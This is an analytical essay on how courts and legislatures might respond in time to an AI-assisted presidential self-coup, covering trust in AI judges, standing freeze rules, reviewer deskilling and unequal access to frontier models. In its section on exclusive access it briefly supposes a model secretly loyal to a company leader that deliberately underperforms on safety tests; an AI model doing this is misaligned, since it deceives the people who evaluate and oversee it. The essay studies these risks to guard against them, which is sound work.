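In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked members of the public to rate the fairness of imaginary legal proceedings. People generally rated proceedings before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that was easier to understand, and in some versions people rated the AI proceeding no less fair than a human one.

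Participants' reasons matter to anyone who hopes to speed up courts. The gap in perceived fairness seemed to come mainly from doubts about whether the AI would be accurate and thorough. Participants worried less about whether it would let them speak or understand their point of view. Doubts about accuracy could fade as people see AI get more cases right, and if they do, the gap may be temporary.

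In *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2023), Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues reported two similar experiments with 1,822 people. Participants recognised that an AI judge would be faster and cheaper, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to take a case to them. Trust in the AI was especially low in emotionally complex cases.

Both papers covered ordinary disputes in which nobody powerful was telling people to ignore the result. After the Friday order, a payment clerk would face both a ruling and a furious call from the president's office. She might find the AI's reasoning fair and still want a named judge to point to when her boss asks why she obeyed. Even if every clerk accepted an AI ruling, that would show only that people comply. Estlund would still ask what gives the AI the right to decide.

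Rost also discusses an answer to this objection from the philosopher Joseph Raz. On Raz's view, an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and people can judge whether it does from its record, without understanding its reasoning. An AI that decided thousands of parking disputes could build such a record, but self-coups are too rare for an AI that ruled on them to do the same.

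### Standing rules

Legislators can deliberate for as long as they like and still respond within hours if they pass a standing rule years in advance. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) proposes such rules for regulating AI companies. The law would give an expert agency firm deadlines, and if the agency missed one, a default rule would take effect automatically. Congress did this with hazardous waste in 1984. Companies no longer benefited from delay, because after set dates they could not bury certain untreated wastes unless the Environmental Protection Agency had written standards for treating them by then.

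A standing rule against a self-coup could work in a similar way. Suppose a legislature passes this one:

*If the president's office tells two or more agencies to stop following the legislature's instructions, every agency must keep working under the previous day's orders for 72 hours, and the legislature meets at noon the next day without anyone having to call it.*

The president won't declare that the condition has been met, so somebody else has to. The speaker could do it in a minute, but might protect a president from the same party or harass one from another. A court would be more neutral, but somebody would first have to sue. A reasonable compromise might be a panel made up of, for instance, the head of the national audit office, a judge chosen by lot and a senior member of the opposition, with any two able to decide. With a copy of the order and an official willing to confirm it, they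 could settle the matter by phone in a couple of hours.

AI could watch for orders that might meet the condition, but it would make a poor fourth member of the panel. Suppose the president's office sends agencies 2,000 instructions a year and the software wrongly flags one in a hundred. That makes 20 false alarms a year, or a thousand for every real attempt if one happens every fifty years. If each alarm froze the agencies' instructions for three days, they would be frozen for up to 60 days a year, and officials would soon learn to ignore the freezes. A panel that rejected 19 out of 20 alarms would reduce the total to three days a year.

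The panel will also sometimes be wrong, so its decisions should have only mild consequences. A mistaken 72-hour freeze delays some lawful instructions by up to three days. A rule that automatically suspended the president would turn a false alarm into a crisis, and someone might use it to seize power.

The president could capture the panel by slowly filling it with friends, and people could easily overlook this because the panel would have almost nothing to do for years. Choosing the judge by lot makes this harder. The opposition could abuse the rule too, by declaring one emergency after another to stop an elected president from governing. Allowing only one freeze every three months would prevent that, but then a president's allies could use up the freeze on a false alarm the week before the real order. Letting the full legislature end any freeze by a simple majority would be safer.

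Presidents can also argue that a rule doesn't apply. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires US presidents to stop using the armed forces in hostilities after about 60 days unless Congress approves. The 60 days run from a report that the president is supposed to send, and presidents have usually worded their reports to avoid starting the count. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its air operations in Libya past the 60 days, arguing that they didn't amount to "hostilities". A president could similarly argue that the Friday order merely "coordinates communication" with the legislature. That is a good reason to have a panel, rather than the president's lawyers, decide what the words cover.

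The rule partly answers the worry that legislators who voted years ago can't decide about this president. They decided only that nothing changes for three days, after which the current members make the decision. The earlier members also voted without knowing which party it would hurt, which makes the rule easier to accept as fair.

If AI runs the agencies' work, engineers could build the freeze into the software, so that a major change to the AI's instructions takes effect only after 72 hours unless the panel waives the wait. This would slow the seizure rather than speed up the response. The panel would have to be easy to reach at night, because a real cyberattack might require new instructions within minutes. The engineers who maintain the delay would also have to refuse a presidential order to remove it.

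### When institutions treat judgement as a delay

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, objects to the whole effort to make institutions faster. Sahoo argues that an institution that sees human judgement as a bottleneck has good reason to bypass it, and that each time it does, its people get less practice at making decisions. Eventually, in this account, nobody has the expertise or standing to challenge what the AI recommends, even though people still vote and hold the same offices.

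Sahoo's simulation puts the point of no recovery 15 to 20 years away, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, so we can't use them to predict how fast a real court would lose its skills. The mechanism is plausible without them. A tired court can already let an AI-assisted draft through without its usual review, as happened with Judge Wingate's order. If judges approved such drafts for ten years and almost never found a mistake, few would be ready to spot a serious one.

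The proposed remedy is to reserve some important decisions for human deliberation, accepting that they will be slower, so that people remain capable of making them. This conflicts with the need for speed in a self-coup only if the decisions reserved for deliberation include the urgent ones. A legislature could debate its budget and its military AI at full length, and keep a short procedure for an attack on the legislature itself. It could also practise the short procedure once a year to find problems, such as a backup hall without microphones, before an emergency.

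An institution can also test whether its human reviewers still catch errors. If a panel approves a thousand AI recommendations in a row, the AI may be excellent or the panel may have stopped reading. The institution could insert a few recommendations with serious errors and count how many the panel catches. If the panel misses most of them, its review is delaying decisions while providing little protection.

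### Caputo and Broughel on official reasons

A hearing also depends on the government giving its real reasons. Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, argued in a 2026 essay that advanced AI could improve how government agencies perceive, reason, decide and remember, and make them easier for outsiders to scrutinise. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), the economist James Broughel objects that this assumes an agency's published reasoning is the reasoning it actually used. If officials' incentives stay the same, AI may only help them write more convincing justifications for decisions they made on other grounds.

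Broughel's main example is public comments on proposed regulations. A detailed comment used to take expertise and often a lawyer's time, so the agency could infer that the sender had something at stake and probably knew something useful. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, surveyed 52 agency offices, almost all said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in their rules. AI lets anyone produce an expert-sounding comment for almost nothing. Agencies may then discount all comments, and people with real knowledge will have less reason to write. Fraud was a problem even before modern AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 decision about internet regulation were fake.

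In a note published with the reply, Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks AI could help create those incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to oversee agencies' decisions directly. Agencies might be more careful about what they claimed if they knew outsiders would check all of it.

Broughel has the stronger case when outsiders can see only the published document. A model can check whether the document contradicts itself or misquotes a study, but not whether an official wrote it after making the decision. Only a lawsuit brought out the records showing who had really chosen which humanities grants to end. Caputo's proposal would therefore work much better if courts and legislators could demand internal records and use AI to compare them with the official explanation.

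AI might make those records more revealing. An official can tell a clerk in person to stop a hospital's payments, but somebody has to give a model written instructions. If the law required agencies to keep every version of those instructions and store a copy with the courts, a judge could read what the president's office had told the model the day before. Without such a law, the president's office could delete the instructions and have the model write a long report arguing that the payments were inefficient.

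### Which human steps can change

The earlier worked example gave the court three days to decide, which might be divided as follows. The figures are again invented, and the last column shows what makes each time saving possible.

| Part of the decision | Before | After | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a judge and a time | 20 hours | 2 hours | A judge is on call under a standing rule |
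| Reading the papers | 10 hours | 4 hours | AI finds the relevant pages, and the judge reads them |
| The government prepares its answer | 24 hours | 12 hours | Its lawyers use AI too, so the judge can set an earlier deadline |
| The hearing | 3 hours | 3 hours | Nothing |
| Thinking and writing | 15 hours | 9 hours | AI helps with the draft, and the judge checks it |
| Total | 72 hours | 30 hours | |

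Having the judge on call saves the most time, and it needs no AI. The court only had to decide in advance who would answer the phone. Legislatures can also decide in calmer times what counts as an emergency, and where they will meet and how they will vote during one.

About 24 of the remaining 30 hours go to the government's answer, the hearing and the judge's thinking. AI could shorten the answer further, but at some point the government's lawyers would no longer have time to ask officials what happened. The judge could think for less than nine hours in an easy case. If the lawyers had no time to ask and the judge had no time to think, the president's supporters could fairly complain about the ruling, and the president would make sure every agency heard the complaint.

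With the shorter decision, the whole response in the worked example takes 1.95 days instead of 3.7. The seizure takes 1.9 days, so the court is still about an hour late. A temporary restraining order or the 72-hour freeze could close that gap. Both split the decision into a quick, reversible pause and a full argument afterwards.

The officials who receive the ruling also have to decide whether to obey it. Training can prepare them, for example by teaching them which orders they must refuse and whom to call, but nobody can make the decision for them beforehand. Replacing them with AI that always obeyed the courts would save the time they spend deciding, but it would leave nobody to refuse orders if the president had already taken control of the courts.

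## Who gets the stronger AI, and when

In most of the calculations so far, both sides have the same AI. But the president's office may have a better model than the judge who hears the case against the Friday order. Even with the same model, the office could do much more than the judge, because access to AI has five parts: the model, the computing power to run it, data for it to work on, permission to use it, and authority to act on the results.

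### Five parts of access

The table compares what five kinds of American institution would usually have on the night of the order.

| | Model | Computing power | Data | Permission | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | Public models, and some unreleased ones for testing | Large contracts | Payment, tax and police records | The White House decides | Can stop a hospital's payments |
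| Court | Public models | A small budget | Mostly what the parties file | The courts' own guidance | Can order the agency to pay |
| Legislative committee | Models its chamber has approved | Licences the chamber buys | What agencies hand over | The chamber's rules | Can question officials, but needs the chamber to pass a law |
| Newsroom | Public models | What it can pay for | Public records and leaks | Editors decide | Can publish |
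| Opposition group | Public models | Donations and members' computers | What supporters know | The group decides | Can call a protest |

All five can use the public models, but the executive sees some models before the public does. By May 2026, every major US developer had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). A later White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows developers to give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

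The scheme is voluntary. It limits how officials may use the models, so a tester couldn't lawfully pass one to the president's office to help plan a self-coup, but a president who already ignores the legislature might ignore those limits too. Officials also help choose the trusted partners. In August the White House planned to keep the details of the scheme secret, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who would qualify.

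A newspaper could afford to use a strong model. In June 2026 Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for its best public model. At about 500 tokens a page, feeding it the three million pages of Epstein records would have cost around $15,000. Capacity is a bigger problem than price. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. An opposition group that wanted a thousand AI agents working all weekend might not be able to get them at a price it could afford.

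The executive's largest lead is in data. A judge with the best AI model might still know only what the two sides had filed.

The government's lead is less secure when it comes to permission to use the models. In February 2026 President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. When the company announced a much stronger model in April, agencies had to ask the White House budget office whether they could use it, and the office said it was looking into the matter, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). An opposition group can start using a new public model the day it comes out. In a self-coup, though, the president could waive the agencies' rules with a phone call, while judges and legislators would have to change their own.

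Schneier and Sanders would let judges choose their own AI tools, and they worry about one company's product spreading through the whole judiciary. For legislators, they prefer tools under each member's exclusive control. These arrangements would also make it harder for a president to cut off access, since pressuring one supplier would not affect every court and office at once.

Authority probably matters most. Even if everyone's AI has worked out by nine on Friday evening which hospital payments the order affects, only the agency can act on the answer that night.

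### Exclusive access

*AI-enabled coups* describes a more extreme inequality, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call "exclusive access". A few people would control AI that was better than any human expert at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and nobody else would have anything close to it. If many groups had such AI, they could keep each other in check.

Davidson and his co-authors expect access to the strongest AI to narrow in two ways. First, there could be fewer leading developers, because costs rise or a government merges their projects. The first developer to automate AI research could also pull far ahead. Second, fewer people inside each company might have access to its best models. Companies would have good safety reasons to keep dangerous abilities from most employees, but a chief executive could demand an exemption to get more work done, and a head of state could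 demand one for national security. Many researchers now need the best models for their work, but AI could replace those researchers.

Responders might not know that the people seizing power have stronger AI. When the report came out in April 2025, companies did not have to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. A model secretly loyal to a company's leader could also deliberately do badly on safety tests. Courts and legislators would then be preparing for a president with ordinary AI when the president actually had a stronger model.

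No one is known to have access this exclusive. But 2026 provided a milder example of a developer withholding a model from the public.

### The release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that only selected organisations could use the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview. They included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage, about 36 times what the US Senate sought that spring for AI licences.

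Anthropic's stated reason was safety. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic judged that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. It wanted defenders to fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also said it needed better safeguards against dangerous outputs before offering models like this to everyone.

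This was a sensible way to protect software, and it resembles what Davidson and his co-authors recommend for hacking abilities. But it wasn't meant to keep a government in check. None of the partners Anthropic named at the launch was a court, a legislature or a news organisation. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that the National Security Agency did have access, and that the White House had rejected a plan to add about 70 companies. In June, after weeks of work with partners and the government, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

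On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Separate AI systems check each request, and an older model answers those about hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic said more than 95 percent of sessions never switched to the older model. The public therefore got most of the new abilities, but only approved users had the hacking abilities. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access.

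The nine weeks understate the delay, because Anthropic's own staff had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before they announced it.

If the president had issued the Friday order in May 2026, the whole crisis could have fallen within the gap. This would hardly have mattered for much of the response. The hospital's lawyers could have drafted a good complaint with an older model and would still have had to wait for the judge. The gap would have mattered more if someone in the president's office had used the stronger model to break into the legislature's network. The legislature's technicians would have needed an equally good model to find the flaws first, and would have had to ask a company for it over a weekend.

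In a power seizure that takes two years, by contrast, the responders would have the stronger model for all but nine weeks.

### Why access may stay wide

Several companies now build models of roughly similar strength, and each has a reason to sell its best models before rivals sell theirs. The 80,000 Hours article on power concentration describes the risk that only a few people will have access to the strongest AI, and how competition could prevent this. If customers keep getting smarter models, differences in ability between people could shrink. More companies could also build leading models if progress depended less on expensive training and more on giving models extra computing time when people use them.

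Prices can fall quickly too. Fable 5 cost 60 percent less per token than Mythos Preview.

People who can't get the newest commercial models can use *open-weight* ones, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and run. Estimates of how far these lag behind the best closed models vary:

- Epoch AI put the average lag at four months since January 2026. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
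- For hacking skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI safety institute estimated four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
- *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions.

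Some developers may train their models on material close to the public questions, which would explain the difference between public and secret tests. If so, the longer lag is a better guide to how a model would handle the Friday order, which no test covers.

Even with a lag of ten months, a newsroom still has a strong model, and once its staff have downloaded it, no company or official can switch it off. The newsroom may not need a data centre either, because Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from at most a year earlier.

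Open models also help attackers. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000. A legislature that was slow to update its software would have to worry about people with open models as well as a president with exclusive access to a stronger model.

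### When four months is a long time

Davidson and his co-authors would reply that a gap of months becomes much more serious if AI improves faster. If AI research sped up tenfold and open models stayed four months behind, they would be behind by 40 months of progress at the old pace. Forty months before December 2026, the best public model was GPT-4. The lag might shrink if the developers of open models also used AI for research, but they would need strong models and many chips to keep up.

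Someone who downloads a model still needs computing power to run many copies of it. If somebody leaked the agencies' records, a reporter could search them with one copy of an older model. In the same evening, a president's staff could use ten thousand copies of the newest model to check every official's past messages for signs of disloyalty.

### How a government can take access away

A government can also cut off a model that people already use. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US government forbidding any foreign national to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable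 5* (2026).

An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company had claimed it could get around Mythos's safeguards, and that the models had to stay locked until the government strengthened its own security. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. About two weeks later, the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the public got Fable 5 back at the end of June.

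There is no sign that officials wanted to silence critics, and agencies lost access too. But one letter on a Friday evening cut off everyone's access to Anthropic's strongest public model for more than two weeks. A president could use the same power to slow the response to a self-coup. This would be less effective than it sounds, because Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models remained available. A president would have to send several letters to block those too, and still could not block open models that people had already downloaded.

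Officials can also punish a company for refusing to cooperate. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from doing business with Anthropic, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports.

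The courts took much longer. A judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington left a Pentagon declaration in place while it considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the court did so even though it thought the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm. In late August, six months after Hegseth's announcement, Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation unlawful. She wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

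A week later, a senior Pentagon official said Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). This doesn't prove that the Pentagon was defying Lin, since the appeals court in Washington had let a declaration stand.

Anthropic survived the dispute partly because the government wanted its models. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company after calling it a danger. A smaller developer might give in sooner. Mondaq warns that even the executive order's voluntary scheme could become nearly compulsory, because a company that stays out risks scrutiny on national security grounds.

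### Sharing the strongest models

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to share powerful AI with several independent bodies so that no small group has it alone. Who should get it depends on what it can do:

- Developers should normally share AI for strategy widely. If that is too dangerous, they should still give it to auditors, their own employees and board members, and representatives of all political parties.
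- Hacking abilities should go first to people who protect critical systems, with several parties watching how they use them.
- Employees and outside auditors should have AI that can do AI research, so that they can detect secret loyalties.
- Few people should have AI that designs weapons, but several government bodies should oversee it.

*AI-enabled coups* argues that giving everyone an AI ability could help terrorists, but giving it to one person creates the greatest risk of a coup. Withholding it from everyone is safe only if the safeguards also stop each of the developer's own leaders from getting it.

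In 2026, much of the early access went through the executive branch. The Commerce Department tests unreleased models, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, also sent the June letter. To match the proposal, both parties in Congress and the courts would need their own access, under contracts the president couldn't cancel. Developers could offer this without a new law, by giving a court's technical staff a model on the same day the executive branch gets it.

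Giving more people copies of the model would make leaks more likely. Access would also achieve little if the staff had never practised with the model. A legislature whose majority backed the president might not use the model, which is a good reason to give the minority party separate access. Davidson and his co-authors accept that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards. But shared access would be hard to withdraw quietly, since every institution that lost it would notice.

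### Slow progress and rapid progress

The worked example can show how much a lag would matter. Suppose the seizer's AI does its share of the work *s* times faster than people do, and this figure doubles every *d* months. If the responders are *g* months behind, their AI speeds up the same kind of work by

*s* / 2^(*g*/*d*)

With slow progress and wide access, *s* might be 4 and double every two years, with the responders four months behind. Their AI would make the work about 3.6 times faster, close to the seizer's 4. With rapid progress and narrow access, *s* might be 100 and double every two months, with the responders six months behind. Their AI would make the work only 12.5 times faster, compared with the seizer's 100. These figures are invented, and a model's lag on tests doesn't precisely predict its speed at office work.

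As before, the seizure takes nine days of work that AI can shorten and one day of winning people over. The response takes seven days of work that AI can shorten, followed by a court decision that takes three days in the original court or 30 hours in the reformed one.

| Condition | Seizure | Response, three-day decision | Response, 30-hour decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, wide access | 3.25 days | 4.96 days | 3.21 days |
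| Rapid progress, narrow access | 1.09 days | 3.56 days | 1.81 days |
| Rapid progress, responders get the same AI | 1.09 days | 3.07 days | 1.32 days |

If the decision takes three days, the response comes too late in every case, by about 1.7 days when progress is slow and about 2.5 days when progress is rapid and access is narrow. Sharing the best AI reduces the 2.5-day delay to about two days.

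The reformed court does much better. It finishes at almost exactly the same time as the seizer when progress is slow, but 17 hours later when progress is rapid and access is narrow. Sharing the best AI reduces the delay to about five and a half hours, which a temporary restraining order might make up. So unequal access matters most to institutions that have already shortened their human steps.

If rapid progress also let those seizing power replace the people whose agreement they would otherwise need, the seizure would take just over two hours, while even the reformed court needs 30 hours.

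Slow AI progress gives institutions years to adopt tools, train staff and pass standing rules, though someone planning to seize power could use the same years to fill key posts with loyal people. Rapid progress could give a president the most capable AI before a court has approved last year's model.
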